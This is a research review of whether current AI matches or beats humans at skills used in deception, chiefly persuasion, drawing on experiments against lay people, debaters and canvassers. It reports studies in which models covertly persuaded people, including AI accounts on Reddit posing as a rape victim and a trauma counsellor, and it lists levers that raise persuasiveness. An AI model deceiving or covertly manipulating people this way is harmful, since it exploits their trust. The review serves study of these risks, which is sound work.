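# Deception-relevant skills in which current AI matches or exceeds humans

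## What deception requires and how AI is compared with people

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, in pursuit of an aim other than informing them. It usually works through language, which is also the medium of language models. Developers train these AI systems first to continue text, then to converse and follow instructions. Deceiving someone through language requires several skills at once, nearly all of which also have honest uses. Researchers have compared AI with people on these skills one at a time, and whether the AI does better depends a good deal on which people they chose.

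### Deception, persuasion and honest error

The dictionary definition of deception, to cause someone to believe what is false, is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives two examples. In one, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. In the other, she tells him there is no philosophy talk on Friday, which she wrongly believes. Paul ends up with a false belief both times, but many philosophers deny that Steffi deceived him, because she did not intend to mislead him.

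Scholars disagree about whether language models have intentions, which makes intention hard to use as a test of whether they deceive. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, instead say that a system behaves deceptively when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. That outcome can come from the system's training or from the way it operates. By this definition, a model that is told to argue for a wrong answer and regularly convinces people is deceiving them, whether or not it has intentions. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also titled *AI Deception*, further require that the listener act on the false belief, that the action be reasonable given that belief, and that it at least potentially benefit the sender.

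Honest error is harder to separate from deception. Language models sometimes produce fluent statements with no basis in fact, called hallucinations. Chen, Fang and colleagues don't count these as deception because the system gains nothing by them. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, count them as deception in a broad sense, but reserve "strategic deception" for systems that can give true answers and selectively give false ones when instructions or rewards favour it. If deception requires an aim other than informing, a made-up date in a reply meant to inform is a mistake rather than deception, however much harm it does.

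Deception requires bad faith, but in law a seller can misrepresent a car in good faith. In the New Zealand Disputes Tribunal's *QQ v IK YM* (2023), the two parties to a used-car sale disagreed about what the seller had said. If he had said that the car had no issues, and it had defects, that was a misrepresentation whether or not he knew of them. If he had said only that he had not had any issues with the car himself, that was a misrepresentation only if he had in fact had some.

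Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, whether what the speaker says is true or false. Deceptive persuasion is the narrower category of persuading someone of a false claim. Two statements by an American car dealer in *Kesling v. Hubler Nissan, Inc* (2013) illustrate the difference. The dealer advertised a cheap used car as a "Sporty Car at a Great Value Price", and when a buyer asked why the engine idled roughly, it answered that the car would just need a tune-up. The Indiana Supreme Court held that the slogan was mere sales talk, since no reasonable buyer would take it as a promise about performance or safety. The tune-up answer could amount to fraud, because the dealer had inspected the car and should have known that it had serious problems.

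A system's ability to deceive is also separate from its tendency to do so. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in three countries. They counted how often the model used manipulative cues and measured how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. The number of cues did not consistently predict the amount of change. That fits the ordinary meaning of "deceive", since a lie that nobody believes has deceived no one. Evidence of ability therefore has to come from the listener's beliefs, and a transcript full of manipulative cues is weak evidence. Ability matters even in a system with no tendency to deceive on its own, because a person can instruct it to.

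### Four skills in one sale

A seller knows that his car's engine is failing. A buyer has just heard it idle roughly and asks why. The seller wants the sale more than he wants her to know the facts.

Before he answers, the seller needs to work out what the buyer knows and believes. She has noticed the noise but does not know its cause. She may believe that rough idling is cheap to fix, and if she grows suspicious she will take the car to a mechanic. Psychologists call this theory of mind, the ability to represent what others know, believe and want, and to predict their behaviour from it. A seller who lacked it might reassure a buyer about an engine she had never thought to doubt.

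Next he needs a plausible falsehood. "It just needs a tune-up" works well because it accounts for the noise, names a familiar remedy, and is something she cannot check on the spot. "The engine is brand new" would clash with what she has just heard. He could also mislead her without saying anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the palter, a true statement used to imply a falsehood. "It passed its inspection in March" would be a palter if the trouble began in April. If she had never asked, saying nothing might have been enough to deceive her.

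The seller should choose his story to suit the buyer. An amateur mechanic will dismiss the tune-up story, while a first-time buyer who is embarrassed to know nothing about engines may not question it. To choose well, the seller needs knowledge about people, both in general (what sort of person worries about what) and in particular (what her questions and manner reveal about her). He uses theory of mind to track what she believes now, and knowledge about people to guess how she will take a remark he has not yet made.

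She hesitates and says a friend told her to have the car inspected. He now has to persuade her, which means winning her agreement by giving reasons and answering her objections. An honest seller with a sound car would do the same. Experiments on persuasion in general are therefore relevant to deception, though they cannot establish how well a system persuades people of false claims.

Other authors divide the skills differently. Jones and Bergen list theory of mind, wide access to information, hallucination and the tailoring of messages to individuals among the reasons why language models might persuade. Their list overlaps heavily with the four skills in the car sale. Chen, Fang and colleagues divide the necessary capabilities into perception, planning and performing, which makes planning a separate category. In the car sale, planning enters only through theory of mind, when the seller uses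 what he has learnt about the buyer to choose his next move. A deception that lasted for months would need much more planning.

### How to read a persuasive effect

Persuasion has the most developed method for comparing AI with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard form. Each participant first answered three questions about a British policy proposal, and the average gave their level of agreement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader or a human persuader, or to a control condition. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants then rated the same proposal again.

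Random assignment makes the groups alike. If participants could pick their partner, those who chose the AI might be more open to changing their minds, which would make the AI look more persuasive than it is. The control conversation accounts for changes in ratings that come from being asked the same question twice or from having any pleasant chat. The control group talked with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject. The persuasive effect is how much higher agreement is in a persuaded group than in the control group, in percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjusted statistically for each person's starting view, the issue, and differences in skill between persuaders.

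The least expert human persuaders had an effect of 4.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 6.1. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval is entirely above zero, so chance is a poor explanation of the result. An effect of 4.7 points could come from everyone changing their views a little or a few people changing them a lot, so it does not mean that 4.7% of people changed their minds.

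The meaning of an effect size also depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues too used a 0 to 100 scale, but their control participants read information cards that favoured one option. Their effects therefore show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and are not comparable with effects measured against small talk.

### Which people

How AI compares with humans depends heavily on the human baseline, meaning the people researchers compare it with. As an invented example, suppose 800 participants talk to each kind of partner, and every group starts at an average agreement of 50.

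| Partner | Agreement afterwards | Persuasive effect | AI's lead over this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control conversation | 51 | – | – |
| AI | 59 | 59 − 51 = 8 | – |
| Random lay people | 55 | 55 − 51 = 4 | 8 − 4 = +4 |
| Experts | 62 | 62 − 51 = 11 | 8 − 11 = −3 |

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of each difference is √(20²/800 + 20²/800) = 1 point, and the 95% interval is about ±2 points. The AI's lead over lay people is then between 2 and 6 points, and its deficit against experts between 1 and 5. The same AI score of 8 can therefore be reported as beating humans or losing to them, depending on the comparison group. With only 200 participants per group, the standard error doubles, and the interval for the AI's score minus the experts' runs from −6.9 to +0.9. Because that interval includes zero, the experiment would be too small to show which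 scored higher, but it wouldn't establish a tie.

Studies draw their human persuaders from very different pools. Hackenburg and colleagues used five, which together include most of the kinds used in other studies.

| Baseline | Who they were | Pay | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 online workers, representative of the UK | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the best tenth | None |
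| Selected lay people | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | £24 an hour, a bonus for each conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of practice in the tournament |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | £30 an hour, same bonus and prizes | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, choice of issues |
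| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters | As before | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool built around the AI |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice |

The comparisons in this table depend on how people were paid as well as how skilled they were. A crowd worker on a flat wage has little reason to try hard, so an AI that beats one may only have beaten someone who made little effort. The selected lay people and debaters had more reason to try, because their bonus rose with their persuasive effect relative to the AI's.

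A group average also hides the spread within the group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead reporting the share of people a system outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The people and the system would do the same tasks with the same instructions and access to tools. Equal conditions are hard to arrange fully, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks for any important differences between the human and model tests to be reported.

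Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, uses rougher tiers: the median person, the median professional at their own job, the best people alive, and anything beyond them. Linch counts mass campaigns and relationship-building as persuasion too, and on that basis places current AI between the median person and the median professional, but accepts that it beats experts in laboratory conversations. Some of the disagreement about how persuasive AI is therefore comes from how broadly the task is defined, separately from which people AI is compared with.

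### One skill and general capability

One skill is a fairly good guide to an adult's general capability, meaning how well they do across the whole range of intellectual work. Someone who can talk fluently about engines, for example, can usually also remember last week's conversation. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) warn in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* that inferring general capability from one skill fails for AI. They estimated eight capabilities in six Google and OpenAI systems from about 19,500 test items, on a scale where each extra point multiplies the estimated capability by about 2.7. Factual knowledge averaged 5.6, social cognition 4.1 and language 4.0, but action planning averaged 2.0 and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) 0.3.

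Each capability has its own difficulty scale, so scores on different capabilities are only loosely comparable, and the study has no human scores. Several of the six models were small, and the weak spots vary by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 4.25 on action planning, while the next best system scored 2.37. Still, the high scores are in capabilities that would be useful for deception.

How much such strengths help depends on how a task combines them. Prunty and colleagues model this using margins, where a margin is the system's capability minus what the task demands. Suppose a deception calls on four capabilities and the system's margins are +3, +3, +3 and −2. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, the chance of success depends on the average margin, 1.75, and is 85% in the simplest version of their model. If the weakest capability is a bottleneck, the chance depends only on the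 −2 and drops to 12%. Prunty and colleagues did not test which rule real tasks follow.

A seller who lies about a car in a single conversation may need little long-term memory. If the buyer returns a week later with a mechanic's report, the seller has to remember his story and repair it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems that cannot learn continually to people with amnesia, who must relearn the context at every meeting. Because AI's abilities are uneven, it could conceivably become superhuman at persuasion before it is superhuman in general, but it could also be a fluent persuader that cannot keep a deception going. Do current AI systems match or exceed people at persuasion, theory of mind, plausible falsehood and knowledge about people, and if so, which people? Would that be enough for a system below human level in general capability to deceive effectively?

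## Experiments that pit AI persuaders against human ones

### Early results

For several years, experiments mostly found little difference between AI and human persuaders. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. Overall, AI communicators, in roles such as virtual assistant or robot journalist, were about as persuasive as human ones. They were worse at changing people's intentions, but did not differ significantly in their effect on attitudes or behaviour. The article appeared less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so most of these experiments must have tested older and simpler systems. Hackenburg and colleagues recall that an AI debating system from that earlier period could not match the rhetoric of professional debaters.

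Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, looked only at experiments that compared language models directly with people. Seven of the 112 papers they screened qualified, providing 12 separate comparisons and 17,422 participants. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To compare results from different scales, they divided each difference between the AI and human groups by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size (Hedges' g). The average difference was 0.02, which chance could easily produce. It would be 0.4 points on a 100-point scale where individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20.

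However, the 12 results behind this average vary widely, and about 76% of that variation is beyond what sampling error would explain. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format (a live conversation or a single message) or the topic explained the differences. No factor was significant alone, but together they explained 82% of the variation between studies. I would treat that figure with some caution, because a statistical model with several factors can fit 12 results fairly well by chance. The factors also overlap. Every comparison with a GPT-3 model used a single written message, and every comparison with a Claude model used a live conversation, so it is hard to tell whether better models or the conversational format made the difference.

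### Lay people, debaters and canvassers

Newer models in live conversation have done much better. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The first and third measured attitudes, and the fourth measured donations. The second mainly concerns why AI persuades. In it, the researchers coached the debaters and made one version of the AI write at human speed and length.

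The experiments used six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. In the attitude experiments, the researchers instructed all the models to persuade by providing information, the strategy earlier research had found most effective. All persuaders argued for the same ten British policy proposals. The debaters had voted for the proposals they expected to argue best, which gave an advantage to the strongest human group in the first experiment.

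That experiment included the random lay people, the selected lay people and the elite debaters. The researchers chose the selected lay people through a tournament, to find out whether some ordinary people are unusually persuasive. Over three weeks and four rounds, entrants held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 people. The entrants who shifted attitudes most went through to the next round, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The idea came from forecasting tournaments, where a small group of "superforecasters" consistently beats other entrants.

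The elite debaters had competed for 8.9 years on average and included four world champions and 11 continental champions. Besides their paid research, they had about five practice conversations. Their bonus for each conversation, like the tournament winners', was £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. They earned about £8.50 per conversation on average, compared with the £15 they would have earned by matching the AI.

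Debating judges and members of the public may respond to different things, so the third experiment brought in professional canvassers, who persuade strangers for a living. They came from a British fundraising firm and, unlike the debaters, earned no bonus for each conversation.

The AI beat every group. Its own persuasive effect, compared with a neutral chat, was about 12.9 points on the 100-point scale.

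| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (95% interval) | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Selected lay people | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

Skill clearly mattered, since the debaters were almost twice as persuasive as random lay people. The canvassers' long experience gave them no visible advantage over gifted amateurs, which may mean that little of it carried over to typed arguments about policy. These figures pool the AI's results from three experiments. The debaters fell 6.0 points short when compared with only the AI models that competed alongside them in the first experiment.

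Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each of the 275 people in the first two experiments was, to see whether any individual could beat the AI. None of the estimates exceeded the AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received coaching, which was still 4.0 points below the AI. The method pulls extreme estimates towards the group average, because someone with few conversations can score highly by luck. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates (43 debaters were counted twice, before and after coaching) were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance. However, most people held only about 8 to 25 conversations, too few to measure one person precisely. The experiments make it unlikely that many people can beat these models at this task, but they could have missed a very rare exception.

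The AI also led among participants who initially opposed the proposal. Of those who talked with the AI, 48% ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

About 5% of participants in the attitude experiments left before giving their final rating, and in the first two experiments, those talking with people left more often than those talking with the AI. If the dropouts had been the hardest to persuade, their absence would have distorted the comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results to allow for this, and the AI was still more persuasive.

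The set-up may have held the human persuaders back. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, which also stopped debaters from pasting in prepared answers. Persuaders also couldn't start typing until their partner had replied, and everyone communicated in text with a stranger. People might do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video added only a little to the effect of political messages. They also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested. Competitive debaters practise building a case, but deception also depends on working out what a particular person will accept, which people in those jobs practise.

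### Donations, and attitudes months later

The fourth experiment used money because participants lose nothing by moving a slider on a survey, and because earlier research had found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. Each of 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

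Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The difference was 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking with the AI, but most of its advantage came from donors giving more.

Linch argues that the paper overstates this result, since people may treat fractions of a pound differently from real donations. AppcoUK's past donors gave about £36 on average, many times the largest gift possible in the experiment, and participants were giving away a bonus rather than money from their own bank accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that the stakes were low. The experiment shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers to small real choices, though it can't show that someone would hand over their savings.

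When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the attitude experiments rated the same proposals a second time, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the AI still led by 1.5 points. In the donation follow-up, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on how much they gave.

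Participants in persuasion experiments may guess what the researchers want and report a change of mind to please them. They would have little reason to keep doing this ten months later, so the small lasting effect means that at least some of the original change was probably genuine.

How much the fading matters depends on how long the persuader needs the effect to last. A political campaign that talks to voters in spring needs it to last until an autumn election, but a seller who lies about an engine needs the buyer to believe him only until she has paid.

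### A chatbot against a video

Campaigns have advertisements, but they rarely have champion debaters available to text voters one by one. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used advertisements as the human baseline in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In a survey experiment in August 2025, they asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Before answering, participants watched an unrelated video, watched a human advocate argue in favour for 30 to 60 seconds, or talked with one of four chatbots that argued the same side.

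The advocate's video raised the share of participants who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, ranging from 18.8 for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. These are changes in the share of supporters, so they are not comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' results, which are measured in points on an agreement scale.

A second comparison, on raising the minimum wage, is weaker. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used a human result from an earlier experiment. The video had moved opinion by 9.7 points in that experiment, or 5.9 after adjusting for differences between the two sets of participants. The chatbots moved it by 13.6 points. This adjustment can only correct for characteristics that both experiments recorded.

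However skilled the speaker, a video cannot answer an objection or find out what is bothering the viewer, as a live opponent can. It is also much shorter. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, several times what anyone can say in a minute at an ordinary pace. Format makes a large difference even between AI systems. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes an earlier British study with more than 42,000 participants, in which conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages. If a human advocate gained as much from being able to converse, the video's 13.5 points would become roughly 19 to 20.5, about the same as the chatbots' 20.3. This calculation is rough because the two studies used different scales and issues. Still, the format could account for the chatbots' entire lead over the video, but not for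 their lead over the debaters and canvassers, who could also reply.

A video is still the right comparison for a campaign deciding how to spend its money, and it also helps track progress. An earlier experiment in a similar setting, with an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better models. Differences in samples and prompts can also affect results, but newer studies show the same trend when compared with those that Hölbling and colleagues pooled.

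### Little sign of it outside the laboratory

After the US midterm elections of November 2026, Tadepalli (2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*) looked for AI's influence in elections and on social media and found almost none, though some would be expected if AI can beat champion debaters. Tadepalli concluded that success in studies does not carry over to the real world. The first explanation offered is that study participants volunteer their attention, read long messages, and may not hold their views very strongly, whereas a canvasser has to stop people from closing the door.

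The human persuaders in the laboratory also had willing volunteers to talk to, so the volunteers' willingness cannot fully explain why the AI did better. However, it may well inflate the effects of both. It could also favour the AI in particular, because a persuader who writes long messages benefits most from an audience that reads them all. Hackenburg and colleagues say that such sustained conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

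Campaign chatbots are the closest real-world political counterpart to the laboratory experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published a few days before the midterms, describes candidates using them to hold thousands of text conversations a day. According to Tadepalli, who cites CBS News, one campaign got a response from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, but 10% to 20% of those who responded stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

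Other figures come from the organisations running the chatbots. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political says that about 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Defend Our Courts, which used a chatbot to support a candidate in a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million voters and that over 10,000, or about 0.9%, had responded.

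Low reply rates can nearly cancel out a large persuasive effect. If every Wisconsin reply had led to a conversation as effective as those in the laboratory (12.9 points), the average shift among everyone who received a text would have been 0.009 × 12.9, or about 0.12 points. Even if 10% had replied, the average would have been only about 1.3 points. Most people who reply don't have a long conversation, so the real figures are probably lower.

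These rates, though, mostly measure whether people answer political texts. A Republican strategist told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over only when someone responds. The co-founder of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports that ordinary campaign texts have only a small benefit, even on the easier task of getting people to vote at all. According to CBS News, the chatbots record what voters care about and try to change their minds only in some cases.

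Tadepalli's second piece of evidence is advertising. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the midterms, and Republican groups accounted for about 90% of it. Tadepalli reasons that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This evidence is weaker than the reply rates. The experiments measured conversational skill, which a one-way ad does not use. Many other things also affect the gap between polls and results, and they could easily hide a modest effect from the ads.

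Foreign influence operations have had a motive to deceive and few scruples about it. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models. None of the five it covered scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point scale for how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that fluent text does not attract an audience on its own. But the report came out in 2024, well before the models that beat the debaters, and the Breakout Scale does not measure how persuasive the messages were to the few people who read them.

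Simon considers it harder to get people's attention than to persuade them. The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an earlier estimate by a team led by Chen that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is worthwhile for a campaign, but much smaller than the very low cost of running the AI might suggest.

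### Why success could be hard to see

The evidence from elections and influence operations is mainly about reach. It does little to weaken the laboratory results for people who do engage, and the partner at Vector Political told NPR that a few voters talk to the firm's chatbot for hours. Reach matters more to someone who wants to mislead a whole electorate, because he has to win the attention of millions of people who would rather ignore him. A particular buyer, colleague or official may already be in conversation with the person trying to mislead them, so a 1% response rate among strangers is little guide to that case.

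Another difference between honest campaigns and deceivers is that a deceiver would not disclose a chatbot's intent to persuade. NPR reports that California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on 60 British policy issues, found that telling participants a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. A simple label had little effect. An honest campaign that announces its purpose should therefore expect smaller effects than those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where nobody told participants what they were talking to.

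Linch also argues that the evidence might understate what AI can do because researchers may not be getting the best out of the models. Academic studies lag behind the newest systems, and ethics rules prevent researchers from letting a model lie freely. Linch compares two tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, both based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In OpenAI's test, contractors' ratings placed the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers at the University of Zurich then ran the model covertly on the forum, where its accounts reached about the 98th percentile of real users at changing people's minds. The accounts used identities invented to suit their arguments, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

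This suggests that a model with fewer restrictions can persuade more effectively, at least among people who have asked to hear the other side. But the comparison is imperfect, because one test measured the judgements of paid raters and the other measured whether users said they had changed their minds. The Zurich team also abandoned the project after a public backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the accounts' tactics, cites the original results as an anonymous extended abstract that circulated through the website Retraction Watch. Given that source, the 98th-percentile result is better treated as tentative.

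Successful covert persuasion is also hard to observe. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch. People persuaded through a false identity or hidden motive do not know there is anything to report. Influence on a few well-chosen people would not show up in polls. These are good reasons not to treat a lack of known successes as proof of failure, but they are not evidence of success. Linch, with moderate uncertainty, gives more weight to AI's apparently small influence in the world than to the experiments.

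Researchers can get around this problem by doing the covert persuading themselves and measuring the result. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. This design avoids having to get strangers' attention, because people were already using the chatbot for their own purposes. It also tests a realistic route to influence, since Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week.

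Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, close to the effect of Chen and colleagues' chatbots on the immigration question. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to talk about politics.

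The third group came from the same pool and faced the same issue, and one direct conversation shifted its members a long way, so stubborn participants cannot explain why the stealth chatbot had so little effect. More likely, it had to wait for its subject to come up, and people seldom ask a chatbot about a given economic policy. A deceiver would not have to wait if the target had already raised the subject, as the car buyer did when she asked about the engine.

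## Why AI persuades: the number of claims in a conversation

The AI that beat the debaters wrote replies that averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues think the length of the AI's replies explains much of its lead, because a long reply has room for many claims that someone could check. "Norway tried this and costs fell" counts as a checkable claim even if it is false, unlike "This would be fairer." Claim density is the number of checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation.

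On this account, a model can recall something relevant to almost any policy and write faster than anyone can type, so it can fit dozens of claims into a conversation of ordinary length. The listener gets far more support for one side than a human persuader could supply, and ends up agreeing more.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap both by making the debaters more persuasive and by making the AI less so. A coaching tool let the debaters chat with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, they wrote 19% more words per message and made about 1.6 more claims per conversation. That was a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to about 4.6, still very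 few. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. They remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

The researchers also made a version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and aim for about 51 words. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers set a new target each day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

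Here E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the sample already collected. If E was 51 words and a model had averaged 57 by the halfway point, its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words. The final average was 55 words.

The constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the ordinary version. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary version (2.8 to 5.5) and tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0, −1.7 to 1.6). Its conversations lasted 6.4 turns and the ordinary AI's lasted 6.5, so people getting bored and leaving early does not explain the drop in persuasiveness.

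Participants' ratings of their partner also changed as the account predicts. When the AI was constrained, ratings of its arguments' strength and of how much people had learnt each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well people felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 to 7 points.

Because assignment was random, the constraint caused the loss of persuasiveness. However, the constraint changed the AI's speed, the length of its responses and its number of claims all at once, and also made it seem more human. The experiment shows that the AI needs its high output to beat experts, but not whether the claims are the important part of that output.

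### What a fit across 13 conditions can show

Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the average number of claims in each of the 13 human and AI conditions from their first two experiments against that condition's persuasive effect. They used a logarithmic scale for claims, so going from 10 to 20 counts the same as going from 20 to 40. A straight line through the points had an R² of 0.89, meaning it accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions.

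A fit this close strongly suggests that the number of claims and persuasion are related. The fit also held among the AI conditions alone (0.90) and the human ones alone (0.89), so it does not simply reflect a difference between AI and humans. However, those experiments had only four human groups, and four points can easily fall close to a line by chance.

The 13 points are averages over many conversations, so the line does not explain 89% of the variation in how much individuals changed their minds. The figure is also imprecise because there are so few points, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 67% to 97%. Nobody randomly assigned persuaders a number of claims, so anything that tends to accompany claims, such as detail or relevance, could account for some of the persuasion.

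When Hackenburg and colleagues counted only accurate claims, R² fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They take this to suggest that the number of claims matters whether or not the claims are true. The drop is suggestive, but 13 data points are too few to distinguish the two values with much confidence. Software also checked the claims, and if it misjudged some, the count of accurate claims would predict persuasion less well even if accuracy mattered.

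Their analysis of individual conversations is more helpful. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between human persuaders and the unconstrained AI (−0.9 points for humans, with an interval from −3.0 to 1.1). When they included the number of claims and the number of words in the same model, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion, which is evidence that length alone isn't the explanation.

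The number of claims doesn't explain the tie between the coached debaters and the constrained AI as well. Going from 37 claims to 12 made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive, or about 2.6 points for each halving. At that rate, debaters making 4.6 claims should have finished about 3.6 points behind an AI making 12, but they tied. Either champion debaters choose better claims, or skilled people contribute something that can't be measured by counting claims.

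### What makes one model more persuasive than another

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, compared 19 AI models by having them argue about 707 British political issues. Its three experiments involved 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, giving 76,977 participants in total. Simon's comparison of conversations with single messages comes from this study, which also estimated how much several other features contribute to persuasion.

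| Feature | What changed | Change in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times as much computation in initial training | +1.6 points |
| Further training: selecting replies | A second model picked the most promising of 12 or more candidate replies | +2.3 for open models, +0.6 for leading commercial ones |
| Further training: imitation | The model learnt to copy about 9,000 successful conversations | +0.3, not significant |
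| Prompting | An instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
| Personalisation | Information about the participant | +0.4 |

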